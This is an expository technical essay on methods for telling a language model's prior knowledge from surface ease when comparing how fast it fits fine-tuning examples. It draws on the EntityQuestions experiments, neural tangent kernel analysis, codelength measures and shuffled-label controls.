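# Control baselines for telling prior knowledge from surface ease when comparing how fast language models fit training examples

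## Known facts are fitted faster than unknown ones

A large language model first learns about the world during pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller set of examples, often questions paired with the answers they want. Training passes through this set many times, and each complete pass is called an epoch. For each example, the training procedure computes a loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the labelled answer, and adjusts the model's parameters to lower it. A loss near zero means the model gave the label a probability close to 1, and a loss of 8 means a probability of about 1 in 3,000.

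Much of the research on facts uses closed-book question answering, in which the model must answer a question such as "What is the capital of Toledo District?" from its parameters alone. It has fitted a training example once it gives the labelled answer. Models fit some examples within an epoch or two and others only after dozens, and researchers often take a quick fit as a sign that the fact was already stored in the model before fine-tuning.

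That reading belongs to a wider dispute over whether fine-tuning draws out knowledge or teaches it. In 2023 Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that later training mostly shows it which format to answer in. Their evidence was that 1,000 good examples could turn a pretrained model into a competent assistant. Critics replied that on many tasks performance levels off only after a good deal of fine-tuning, which is odd if the model already had the ability. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, attributed the dispute to undefined terms and replaced them with a measurable quantity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on a task, given the model's weights. Programs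 of about 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of their tasks, but getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained typically took megabytes to gigabytes. Abilities a model already has can therefore vary widely in how accessible they are. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* gives an example of easily accessible ability, in which training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of what fine-tuning adds.

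These results concern skills. Isolated facts differ because general ability can't supply the birthplace of an obscure musician. The model must either already hold the association in its parameters or learn it during fine-tuning. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) notes that these cases are hard to tell apart before training, since a latent capability and an absent one can produce identical initial scores. The course of learning may distinguish them. *Bits That Count* reports that when training draws out an existing capability, a few bits of information in a single example can produce a large part of a model's maximum performance. For facts, the corresponding observation is that models fit known ones faster than unknown ones.

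### PaLM 2-S on EntityQuestions

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) investigated whether training a model on facts new to it makes it give false answers elsewhere. To do this, they sorted training examples by what the model already knew, and they also found that it fitted known facts faster than unknown ones.

The researchers used PaLM 2-S, the middle of five sizes in Google's PaLM 2 family, in its pretrained form without instruction tuning. The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from subject-relation-object triples in the Wikidata database by putting each subject into a fixed template, such as "Where was [E] born?". The researchers drew 12 relations at random for training. They discarded questions with more than one correct answer, and training examples that shared a subject or object with the test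 set.

Each question was classified using the model's answers to ten prompts, each opening with four solved examples from the same relation. For each prompt, the model gave one greedy answer, always picking the most probable next token, and 16 random samples at a temperature of 0.5, which allows some variation. This produced 170 answers per question and more than 15 million for the dataset. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the label exactly.

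| Category | Rule | Number in the training pool | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All ten greedy answers are correct | 19,528 | Who founded Science of Mind? Ernest Holmes |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are correct | 20,674 | What is the capital of Toledo District? Punta Gorda |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is correct, but at least one sample is | 13,825 | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? Journalist |
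| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is correct | 27,673 | Where is Benedict located? Hubbard County |

The first three categories are the known examples. WeaklyKnown is the closest to latent knowledge, meaning knowledge that the model does not show under ordinary prompting. The classification has some errors. Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers that failed the exact match and found that 90 were wrong, six were paraphrases of the right answer and four were right at a coarser or finer level of detail. But after fine-tuning, their models got at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right, so they had hidden knowledge that this kind of training could bring out for few of those questions.

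Every training set contained 6,142 examples. This is the size of the smallest of the four categories in each relation, summed over the twelve relations, so any category could fill a whole training set without changing the mix of relations. The researchers varied the share of Unknown examples and updated all the model's parameters for 50 epochs, with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 1e-5.

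In the run with equal numbers of known and unknown examples, accuracy rose much sooner on the known half. Performance on a separate development set peaked after about five to ten epochs, when the model had fitted most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. By epoch 50 it had fitted every example. The model fitted known examples sooner in all the mixtures. Runs with learning rates ten times higher and ten times lower supported the overall conclusions.

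Gekhman and colleagues interpret the curves as evidence that language models have difficulty learning new facts through fine-tuning and mostly learn to bring out the ones they already have. By difficulty they mean only slow convergence. They also found, using a linear model of test accuracy, that fitting a training set of only known examples was associated with a gain of 7.3 percentage points, while fitting one of only unknown examples was associated with a loss of 8.3. The categories therefore probably reflect more than how easy the questions are, though this evidence concerns the effects of fitting rather than its speed.

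The experiment supports the inference that if a model doesn't know a fact, it will fit that fact slowly. Concluding from a quick fit that the model already knew the fact reverses this inference. The reverse inference requires ruling out other causes of a quick fit, which the experiment did not set out to do.

### What the design held fixed

Within a run, known and unknown examples had the same model, optimiser settings and number of exposures. They also had the same mix of templates, because the researchers drew the same percentage of Unknown examples from every relation. In the training pool, 4,170 of 7,921 birthplace questions were Unknown, compared with 364 of 7,890 questions about which country a place is in. Without the balancing, the unknown group would have had more questions about birthplaces and music labels, and the known group more about countries and capitals, so comparing the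 two curves would partly have meant comparing templates.

The balance holds for comparing known with unknown examples, but not necessarily for comparing the three grades of known examples within a mixed run. HighlyKnown examples are plentiful in the country and capital relations and scarce in those for music labels and places of education, so the curve for each grade may still reflect which templates are most common in that grade.

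The researchers matched nothing else within a relation, so known and unknown facts could still differ in at least three ways, including answer frequency and answer length. Answer frequency is how often an answer appears as a training label. A large city may be the label for dozens of birthplace questions while a village appears once, and each repetition gives the model more practice at producing the common answer. Length matters because an exact match requires every token to be right, and a one-token answer has fewer tokens to get wrong than "Hubbard County".

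An entity's popularity is harder to classify as prior knowledge or surface ease. Pretraining text mentions famous people more often, which makes the model more likely to know facts about them but may also make it easier to attach new information to their names. Popularity could therefore speed up fitting even when the model doesn't know the fact in question. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2026) includes popularity as a separate regression term for this sort of reason.

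The sorting procedure ties the known label to answer frequency. An example counts as known after one correct answer in 170 attempts, and each prompt displays four answers of the right type. A model with no knowledge of a musician will sometimes be right by guessing large American cities, most often when the correct answer is a common one. Gekhman and colleagues argue that an occasional correct answer must reflect some association with the fact. This is persuasive for rare answers, but much less so for a question whose plausible answers are a few dozen countries. They could have avoided the sorting problem by using invented facts, but decided against it because they feared that fake facts would behave differently from real ones.

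They also name the use of a single model as a limitation, and PaLM 2-S is an old one by now.

### The 2026 reconstruction

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, recreated the experiment with three open models: Qwen 2.5 at 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 at 8 billion. They used the same dataset and sorting method, with 20 prompts per question, each containing three solved examples. They trained only on the two ends of the scale, using 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown examples from four relations: the country a place is in, capitals, the language of a work, and a work's country of origin.

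The curves have two stages. In the first one to two epochs, the smallest model reached near-perfect accuracy on the known examples, while its accuracy on known facts held out of training peaked at 93%. Accuracy on the unknown examples rose later, to a final 94.6%, while accuracy on the held-out facts fell by about 15 points. Without the unknown examples in training, accuracy on the held-out facts stayed stable. Both larger models showed the same two stages, so the pattern is not peculiar to PaLM 2-S.

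In another run, Kaplan and colleagues updated only the transformer's attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and not its feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. The model still fitted 94.6% of the known examples but only 1.0% of the unknown ones, a sharper separation than the difference in fitting speed. Fitting a HighlyKnown example seems to require little more than learning the answer format, which is unsurprising because the model had given the right answer under every prompt before training. This also limits what we can conclude about latent knowledge from the reconstruction, because facts that a model recites on request are not latent, and the WeaklyKnown examples, which might be, were not in the training set.

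Templates are less tightly controlled here than in 2024. Kaplan and colleagues do not describe balancing relations between the two groups, and the share of Unknown examples in their development data ranges from 7.9% for questions about a place's country to 35.6% for questions about capitals. If the training sample followed those proportions, capital questions were over-represented among the unknown examples. Answers to capital questions seldom repeat, while the names of countries and languages recur often. This difference in repetition could account for part of the gap between the curves.

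### Ways of measuring fitting speed

Both experiments produced accuracy curves, which show the share of a group of facts that the model answers correctly after each epoch. A curve describes the group well but gives little information about any one fact in it.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi compared individual facts by recording the epoch at which the model first gave the correct answer. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 800 medical terms paired with their catalogue codes (ataxia is HP:0001251) and counted a term as latently known if at least one of 50 random samples produced its code. This definition is somewhat broad because it also includes terms whose codes the model gives under greedy decoding, but they excluded terms that were correct at the outset from the timing calculations. The mean time to a first correct answer was 2.9 epochs with latent knowledge and 11.4 without. About 30% of the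 terms without latent knowledge had still not been learned when training stopped at epoch 20, so they had no first correct epoch. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi accounted for these terms with survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study.

A model's first correct answer on an example can be a fluke. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, a 2018 study of image classifiers, counted how many times the network saw each example before first getting it right, and how often it later forgot it. The rank correlation between the two counts was only 0.56. One remedy is to count all the epochs in which the answer is correct. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022) describes this measure as more stable and credits the suggestion to Jiang and colleagues.

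Accumulated loss dispenses with the threshold between right and wrong. *Unsupervised Difficulty Estimation with Action Scores* (2020) adds up an example's loss over all epochs and treats the sum as its difficulty. This picks up progress that has not yet changed the answer, but it gives great weight to where the example started. Two made-up examples show how the ranking can flip:

| | Loss before epoch 1 | Before 2 | Before 3 | Before 4 | Before 5 | Sum | First correct |
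|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare surname | 8.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 8.4 | after epoch 1 |
| Common country | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 4.2 | after epoch 4 |

The model fits the surname faster when speed is measured by the first correct answer, but it fits the country faster when speed is measured by accumulated loss. The country was fairly probable at the start, though the model ranked another answer above it for four epochs. Answer length also affects accumulated loss, because loss is summed over an answer's tokens. Longer answers therefore accumulate more loss unless the researcher divides by the token count.

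A related measure comes from data compression. The prequential codelength of a training set is the sum of the model's losses on each example just before it trains on that example for the first time:

$$L_{\text{preq}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p_{i-1}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $p_{i-1}$ is the model after the first $i-1$ examples, $x_i$ is the next question and $y_i$ its label. The sum is the number of bits (or natural-log units) a sender would need to transmit the labels to a receiver who trains an identical copy of the model along the way. Donoway and colleagues subtract the number needed to transmit the labels of $n$ fresh examples using the final model, and call the difference excess description length (EDL). *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) instead subtracts the final model's loss on the same training examples, which leaves the area between the learning curve and that final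 loss.

The choice between these two matters a great deal for isolated facts. Suppose a model memorises thousands of unknown birthplaces over 50 epochs. Its loss on those examples falls almost to zero, so the second calculation gives a large value. Its loss on new birthplaces stays high, because knowing one person's birthplace barely helps to predict another's, so EDL stays small apart from whatever the model learned about the format. Accuracy on the training examples would reach 100% in the same run. EDL is also a property of a whole training set, so it cannot rank individual facts.

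Measures of single examples usually disagree less than in the made-up case above. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, compared several such scores, including mean loss, mean accuracy and the time at which a network learns an example for good, and found most of them strongly correlated. But the scores varied between runs, and even after averaging over five runs, a second set of five moved the median example by 3 to 10% of the whole ranking. *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020) also found broad agreement between scores, except that loss late in training stopped tracking the others, perhaps because it was close to zero for every image. All this work used image classifiers, and language models may differ, but the variation between runs is a reason to distrust a measurement of how fast a model fits a single fact in a single run.

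Fitting speeds can be compared within a training run but rarely between runs, partly because the number of updates in an epoch varies. An epoch in the 2024 experiment was 48 parameter updates (6,142 examples in batches of 128). In the 2026 reconstruction, it was 1,000 updates (16,000 examples in batches of 16), at a learning rate five times higher. Known facts that took "one to two epochs" to fit in 2026 therefore went through more updates than those that took five to ten epochs in 2024.

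### Two explanations of a fast fit

One explanation is prior knowledge: pretraining left an association between the question and its answer, and fine-tuning only had to strengthen it. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi suggest, while acknowledging that this is speculative, that such an association gives the model a head start by narrowing the search to a few likely answers.

There is good evidence that prior exposure can produce a gap in fitting speed on its own. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented a set of biographies and made some of them known to a model by continuing its pretraining on them. After three epochs of fine-tuning, the model had fitted over 95% of the questions about the known biographies and about 50% of the questions about the others. Even so, if the two groups were equally large, about one in three of the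 examples fitted by that point would concern a person absent from the model's earlier training data.

The other explanation is surface ease. A model could fit an example quickly without prior knowledge of the entity if the answer is short or common among the labels, or if the template and wording allow few answers.

Prior knowledge depends on both the model and the fact, so one model can have it where another lacks it. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi stress this about latent knowledge in particular. Any speed advantage from prior knowledge should also disappear when a question is paired with the answer to a different question. Surface ease depends mostly on the training set, because a short, common answer is short and common whichever model trains on it.

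## Why easy examples and known examples produce similar learning curves

A model fits an example quickly if its initial answer is nearly right or if each training step removes a large part of the error. Prior knowledge and surface ease can each produce either condition. The mathematics of gradient descent shows why in a simplified setting, and data compression provides a way to express an easy example's advantage in bits.

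### Gradient descent with a fixed kernel

Suppose that a model outputs one number for each training question, such as its score for the labelled answer, and that training should bring this number to a target. Let $r_j$ be the error on question $j$, meaning the target minus the current output $f_j$. Gradient descent moves the parameters $w$ in the direction that reduces the squared errors fastest. For very small steps, and with time measured in steps multiplied by the learning rate,

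$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \sum_k r_k \nabla f_k$$

up to a constant factor. The gradient $\nabla f_k$ lists how strongly each parameter affects the output for question $k$. Moving the parameters changes the output for question $j$ too, so its error follows

$$\frac{dr_j}{dt} = -\sum_k \Theta_{jk}\, r_k, \qquad \Theta_{jk} = \nabla f_j \cdot \nabla f_k$$

Researchers call the matrix $\Theta$ the neural tangent kernel. When the same parameters affect the outputs for questions $j$ and $k$ in the same way, the entry $\Theta_{jk}$ is large, and correcting one answer also changes the other. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) likewise splits one example's influence on another into the similarity of the two examples and the strength of the update.

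If $\Theta$ stays constant during training, the equations have an exact solution. An eigenvector $v_i$ of $\Theta$ is a pattern of errors across the training set that shrinks without changing shape, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the rate at which it shrinks. Splitting the starting errors $r_0$ into these patterns gives

$$\text{loss}(t) = \sum_i e^{-2\lambda_i t}\,(v_i \cdot r_0)^2$$

The loss therefore falls quickly if the starting errors are small, or if they lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues.

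Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, used a version of this formula to explain why networks fit true labels faster than random ones. Their networks were very wide and started with outputs near zero, so the starting errors were essentially the labels. The networks were trained on pairs of image classes from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR (small photographs). The true labels lay mostly along the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, while random labels were spread almost evenly across all the eigenvectors. Labels constructed to lie along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue took the longest to fit. These networks started from random parameters and had no prior knowledge, so the differences in fitting speed came entirely from how the labels related to the images.

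Pretraining also affects how fast a network fits examples. The starting error is the target minus the pretrained network's output, and the kernel comes from the pretrained weights, so pretraining can speed up a fit through either. *Predicting Training Time Without Training* (Zancato, Achille and colleagues, 2020) applied the formula to image networks pretrained on ImageNet. For tasks with five classes of images, the paper predicted how many steps fine-tuning would take without running the fine-tuning. With ordinary gradient descent, 95% of the predictions were within 13% of the actual number, and with the stochastic version, which trains on random batches, they were within 20%.

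### Small errors and shared directions

Suppose each of fifty questions has a gradient with a part of its own and a part shared by all fifty. The separate parts add 1 to each diagonal entry of $\Theta$, and the shared part adds 0.2 to every entry. If all fifty errors are equal, they form an eigenvector with eigenvalue $1 + 50 \times 0.2 = 11$. Without the shared part, the eigenvalue would be 1.

A shared part can arise in at least two ways. All fifty labels might be "France", so raising the score of "France" for this template corrects every answer at once. Or the fifty answers might all differ, but the model stored them all in pretraining, and a single adjustment, such as attending more to the name in the question, makes it produce all of them.

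| Fifty questions | Error at the start | Eigenvalue | Time until the error is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer to all, no facts known | 1 | 11 | 0.21 |
| Different answers, all latent | 1 | 11 | 0.21 |
| Different answers, each half right at the start | 0.5 | 1 | 1.61 |
| Different answers, no facts known | 1 | 1 | 2.30 |

The top two rows have identical curves throughout, so no measurement of fitting speed could distinguish them. Latent knowledge that is completely invisible before training doesn't change the starting errors, so it can speed up a fit only by changing the kernel. Repeated answers, shared templates and cues in the wording also act through the kernel.

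An eigenvalue can also be large because the output for a single question is very sensitive to the parameters. A stored fact might well have this effect, since a small parameter change could be enough to make the model produce it. But a one-token answer, or a name that appeared often in the model's earlier training, might have the same effect.

In the attention-only run by Kaplan and colleagues, the model fitted the known examples but almost none of the unknown ones. This is some evidence that known facts can be fitted through a shared adjustment, though latent facts may behave differently.

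Latent knowledge often lowers a model's starting loss without changing its greedy answer. Suppose a model gives the right birthplace a probability of 5% but ranks two other towns above it. Its greedy answer is wrong, as it would be for an unknown fact, but its starting loss is lower. A low starting loss doesn't prove knowledge, though, because a model that has only learned that many musicians come from London will also give London a fair probability.

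Language models train on cross-entropy rather than squared error. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) shows that, with this loss, the gap between the label and the predicted probability drives each update. The gap is 0.9997 for a right answer with a probability of 1 in 3,000 and 0.993 for one with a probability of 1 in 150. The first updates are therefore almost equally strong, even though the second answer starts out twenty times as probable. The second answer still has an advantage because its probability has less far to rise.

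Common answers have an advantage in nearly all neural networks. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) found that networks first learn the best response that ignores the input, which for squared error is the average label. Bias terms, which a network adds regardless of its input, drive this early stage. An output bias affects all examples alike, so it adds a shared part to every entry of the kernel, much like the 0.2 in the example above.

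### Where the fixed kernel fails

The kernel stays constant in an idealised network of infinite width, whose parameters barely move during training. In a real network, it changes with the parameters. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that networks often operate far from the infinite-width limit, and that the kernel then evolves towards the function the network is learning. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a fixed kernel cannot be the crux of deep learning.

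Fine-tuning suits the approximation better than training from scratch does, because pretrained weights usually move less. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested the approximation on RoBERTa-base, a small model that fills in masked words, using 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. They checked whether the outputs changed in proportion to changes in the parameters and whether the gradients stayed roughly as they were before training. Both conditions held consistently in eight tasks. The exceptions included three tasks about whether one sentence follows from another or answers it, and one task whose prompt was only a colon.

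Malladi and colleagues proved that very wide models behave like fixed kernels during fine-tuning if pretraining has already come close to solving the task. If something similar holds for individual facts, the kernel approximation should be good for known examples and poor for unknown ones, which would make it unreliable for comparing the two. However, none of the tasks they tested involved recalling facts.

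The approximation also gets worse as the parameters move further from their pretrained values. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) added a penalty for this movement and compared the fine-tuned model's outputs with those of its fixed-kernel approximation. On a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, the gap was 1.06 with the strongest penalty and 1.47 with none. The strongest penalty also lowered accuracy from about 80% to 75%, but milder ones barely affected it. They trained only small added matrices in a few layers for ten epochs. Gekhman and colleagues updated every parameter for 50 epochs, which could change the kernel much more.

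The choice of optimiser causes a separate problem. Adam, a common optimiser for language models, rescales each parameter's gradient using that gradient's past values. Malladi and colleagues derived a kernel for early training with Adam, but they cite a result that no kernel describes Adam in general when batches are large.

Comparing speeds may not require a fixed kernel. According to *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025), a language model's kernel changes during fine-tuning, but its directional structure remains remarkably stable. Training then follows the same path as with a fixed kernel, but faster or slower. This would change how many steps each fit takes, but not the order in which the model fits the examples.

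The fixed-kernel formula fails most clearly for models that learn facts from scratch. In the formula, the loss is a sum of decaying exponentials, so, as Zancato and colleagues point out, its curve must be convex, meaning steepest at the start and flatter from then on. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on invented biographies, and the loss curve was not convex. The loss fell quickly while the model learned how often each answer occurs, stayed flat for a period roughly proportional to the number of people in the data, and then fell again as the model learned facts about individuals.

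During the flat period, the models developed attention patterns that connect an answer to the person's name. Through these patterns, an error in the answer can correct what the model stores about that person. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a fresh model the attention patterns of a trained one, the flat period disappeared. A large pretrained model presumably has such patterns already. They would help it fit known facts, but they would also help it attach new answers to names, so it could fit an example faster even if it didn't know the fact.

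Even when the kernel changes, the equation for $dr_j/dt$ still holds at each moment with the current kernel. Two models with the same starting outputs can therefore diverge only because their kernels differ, at the start or later. But the curves no longer have an exponential shape, so we can't read a fixed rate for each example from them.

### Prequential codelength and excess description length

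EDL, the prequential codelength minus the final model's cost for as many fresh examples, can be written as a sum over the training examples:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ -\log_2 p_{i-1}(y_i \mid x_i) - L_{\text{test}} \right]$$

Here $L_{\text{test}}$ is the final model's average loss, in bits, on new examples from the same distribution. Each bracket measures how much worse the model was before training on example $i$ than the final model is on average, so EDL is large when training improves predictions a lot and the improvement takes many examples.

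Only the first pass through the data contributes to the codelength. The loss on a first exposure can be low because of what the model learned in pretraining or from earlier examples, but not because it has memorised the example. Codelength therefore measures something different from accuracy curves over many epochs. Two models could have the same codelength even if one needs five epochs to memorise a set of birthplaces and the other needs forty.

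Both quantities also depend on the training algorithm. Donoway and colleagues compare two runs of gradient descent that are identical except that one uses a tenth of the other's learning rate. The slower run has higher losses for more of the first pass, so its codelength is longer even if both runs end with the same model. They also note that an aggressive learning rate can lengthen the codelength by making the early predictions worse. A difference in codelength between two groups of facts is therefore informative only if both groups went through the same training. A single run gives only an estimate, because codelength varies with the sample of examples and their order.

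Donoway and colleagues divide by the number of tokens to correct for answer length when they compare datasets, but this can overcorrect. Suppose a model's loss is 8 bits on "Hubbard" and almost zero on "County" when it follows "Hubbard". The average is about 4 bits per token, so the answer seems half as hard as a single-token answer with a loss of 8 bits, although the model had equally little prior knowledge of both.

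EDL also doesn't show what kind of thing the model has learned. Donoway and colleagues stress that it measures better prediction, not knowledge in any deeper sense. Its expected value is zero when labels are purely random, but any regularity that helps the model predict new examples, including a skewed distribution of answers, can make it positive.

### Learning the answer format

A model often has to learn the format of the answers as well as their content. If the labels have the form "The answer is X", a pretrained model will at first spread its probability over many other ways of replying. The fixed words are the same in every example, so it learns them quickly. Suppose these words add 6 bits to the loss on the first example, and this amount falls steadily to zero over the first 50 examples. Learning the format then adds about 150 bits to the total codelength. The loss curve drops sharply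 at the start, even if the model has not learned or recalled any facts.

Learning the answer format lowers the loss on known and unknown examples alike, but it raises accuracy only where the model can already supply the right answer, whether from knowledge or by a lucky guess. A model that replies "Punta Gorda is the capital" fails an exact-match test until it learns to give only the name. The resulting rise in accuracy looks as if fine-tuning has brought out a fact, when the model only needed to learn the format. Solved examples in the prompt reduce this problem by showing the model the format before training begins. Gekhman and colleagues used them when sorting their facts.

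Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer tokens or teaching the format beforehand. Identifying format learning from the shape of an EDL curve would be riskier. In their main text, EDL per example falls at first as the dataset grows, but in an appendix derivation it rises, and both results rest on toy models.

### How much answer frequency is worth

Suppose that a model trains on two groups of questions and knows none of the facts in either. Group A has four possible answers, with frequencies of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Group B has 64, all equally common. The model can tell the groups apart by their templates. Without knowing any facts, the best it can do is to give each answer a probability equal to its frequency. Its average loss is then the entropy of the answers:

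$$H_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{1}{8}\cdot 3 + \tfrac{1}{8}\cdot 3 = 1.75 \text{ bits}, \qquad H_B = \log_2 64 = 6 \text{ bits}$$

The model does 4.25 bits per question better on group A. Zucchet and colleagues call the entropy the "no knowledge baseline". Their models reached it in the short first phase of training, before learning which answer belonged to which person.

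Equal starting losses would not prevent this. If the model begins by treating 64 answers as equally likely in both groups, its loss is 6 bits on each. The loss on group A then falls to 1.75 bits as the model learns how often each answer occurs, while the loss on group B stays at 6. The accuracy curves also separate. The model can get half of group A and about 1.6% of group B right by always giving the most common answer, so half of group A appears to be fitted almost at once.

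To get the same advantage from real knowledge, the model would have to know 71% of the answers in group B. Its average loss would then be 1.75 bits, assuming it knew those answers with certainty and guessed evenly among the 64 possible answers for the rest. Someone who read the low loss as a sign of knowledge could therefore conclude that the model knows most of the facts when it knows none of them.

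EDL does not remove the confusion. Suppose the loss on group A falls steadily from 6 to 1.75 bits over the first 100 questions and then stays there. Over those questions, the excess over 1.75 bits averages a little more than 2 bits, so EDL is about 210 bits, compared with zero for group B. EDL correctly measures what helps with new questions, since the frequencies do help, but none of the 210 bits concerns a particular fact.

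If the model goes on to memorise group B over many epochs, EDL for that group could become negative. Zucchet and colleagues found that models start giving overconfident answers about unfamiliar people as soon as they learn facts about individuals. This overconfidence would push the loss on fresh questions above 6 bits.

### Sources of speed

At least six things can make a model fit an example quickly, and several of them usually act together:

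- The answer format is common to many examples, so the model learns it early. It helps one group more than another if their answers take different forms, such as dates and names.
- A frequent answer benefits from repetition, and may also start with a lower loss if it was common in the pretraining text.
- A short answer is easier to get exactly right, although the later tokens of a long one are sometimes easy to predict from the first.
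- Cues in the wording narrow the choice of answers. A Finnish surname makes Helsinki a likelier birthplace than Lima, even if the model has never met the person. It may know such links from pretraining or learn them from other training examples.
- A familiar entity may be easier to connect with a new answer, because the model already has a distinct representation of the name. This is knowledge about the entity, but it need not include the fact in question.
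- A stored fact links this particular question with this particular answer. It can lower the starting loss or make the output easier to correct, and it is the only item on the list that counts as prior knowledge of the fact.

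## Shuffled and random labels

Researchers can break the link between a question and its stored answer by giving each question the answer to another one, then training a second copy of the model on the reassigned pairs. The questions stay the same and, depending on the method, the answer lengths, the answer frequencies and the kinds of answer that go with each template do too. If the model fits the true pairs faster than the reassigned ones, the features that stayed the same can't explain the difference.

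Researchers have used shuffled and random labels as controls on image classifiers and language models for years, but rarely to measure how fast a pretrained model fits facts. Most of the evidence about the weaknesses of these controls therefore comes from other tasks.

### Three ways to reassign the answers

A uniform draw is a random-label control in which the researcher lists every distinct answer once and picks from the list at random for each question. This changes the answer frequencies, because a village that was the answer to one question now comes up about as often as a capital city that was the answer to many.

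Whole-set and within-template shuffles are both shuffled-label controls. A whole-set shuffle randomly reassigns the existing labels among all the questions. Every answer appears as often as before, but a question about a birthplace may now have the answer "Journalist". A within-template shuffle reassigns labels only among questions with the same template, so birthplace questions still get birthplaces.

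The earlier example of two groups of questions shows how much the choice matters. Group A has four answers, with frequencies of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and group B has 64 equally common answers. Suppose the groups are the same size and share no answers. The last column below gives the average loss on group A for a model that has learned everything about the labels except which question each one belongs to.

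| | Answer lengths | Answer frequencies | Kind of answer for each template | Loss on group A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform draw | Changed if common and rare answers differ in length | Changed | Changed | 6.09 bits |
| Whole-set shuffle | Same overall, changed within templates | Same overall, changed within templates | Changed | 4.88 bits |
| Within-template shuffle | Same within every template | Same within every template | Same | 1.75 bits |

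After a uniform draw, the model has to guess among 68 equally likely answers, and $\log_2 68$ is 6.09. After a whole-set shuffle, half the labels on group A's questions come from group B. The model pays 1 bit for not knowing which group a label comes from, and then either 1.75 or 6 bits for the label itself:

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1.75) + \tfrac{1}{2}(6) = 4.875$$

Comparing true pairs with either of these controls would attribute several bits to prior knowledge that come from the template alone. The whole-set shuffle also causes the opposite error in group B, where it lowers the loss from 6 bits to 4.88 because half the labels now come from group A's four common answers. If the model knew none of the true facts in group B, they would look harder to fit than the shuffled ones. The within-template shuffle avoids both errors.

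Even this shuffle preserves answer length only on average. A question whose answer was "Paris" may now have the answer "Hubbard County". The control therefore works for groups of questions but not for comparing one question with its shuffled version.

### What a 1.25-bit gap contains

Suppose the true pairs in group A take 0.5 bits each, while pairs shuffled within the template take 1.75. Both sets have the same template, names, answer lengths and answer frequencies, so the gap of 1.25 bits comes from how questions are paired with answers. If the model learns any answer more easily when the question contains a famous name, that advantage is present in both runs and cancels out.

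But the pairing carries more than stored facts. Suppose the answers in group A are countries, and surnames reveal whether a person is from the most common one. A model with no prior knowledge of these people can predict half the answers with certainty. For the other half, it has to guess among three countries with frequencies of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which gives a loss of 1.5 bits. Its average loss is 0.75 bits, so the surname accounts for 1 bit of the gap. Only the remaining 0.25 bits would be evidence of prior knowledge about particular people.

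A narrower shuffle could remove this cue. If researchers exchanged answers only among people whose surnames suggest the same countries, the loss on the shuffled pairs would be 0.75 bits instead of 1.75. But narrower shuffles also leave more labels unchanged. In this example, half of the questions have revealing surnames, and all of those would keep their true answers.

Accidental matches occur in wider shuffles too. In group A, the chance that a shuffled label is still the true one is the sum of the squared answer frequencies, about 34%. In group B it is 1 in 64. If the aim is to make prior knowledge useless, it is better to leave these matches in, because forcing every label to be wrong makes the labels depend on the truth. Half the questions in group A share a true answer, so they would have to receive the other three answers, and all the remaining questions would have to receive the shared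 one. A model that knew the facts could learn this rule and reach 0.75 bits on labels that are all false.

### Random labels in image classifiers and probes

Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that image networks can fit random labels without much more training time. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues investigated whether networks fit real data in the same way. They trained small networks for one epoch from 100 starting points and recorded how often the networks misclassified each of 1,000 images. With real labels, the networks got some images right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. The error rate varied much less between images when the labels were random.

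As in Arora and colleagues' experiments, the networks had no prior knowledge and fit some images faster because of patterns that many images share. A gap in fitting speed between true and random labels is therefore not evidence of prior knowledge on its own. Isolated facts share fewer patterns than photographs do, but they still share some, such as surnames and other cues in the wording.

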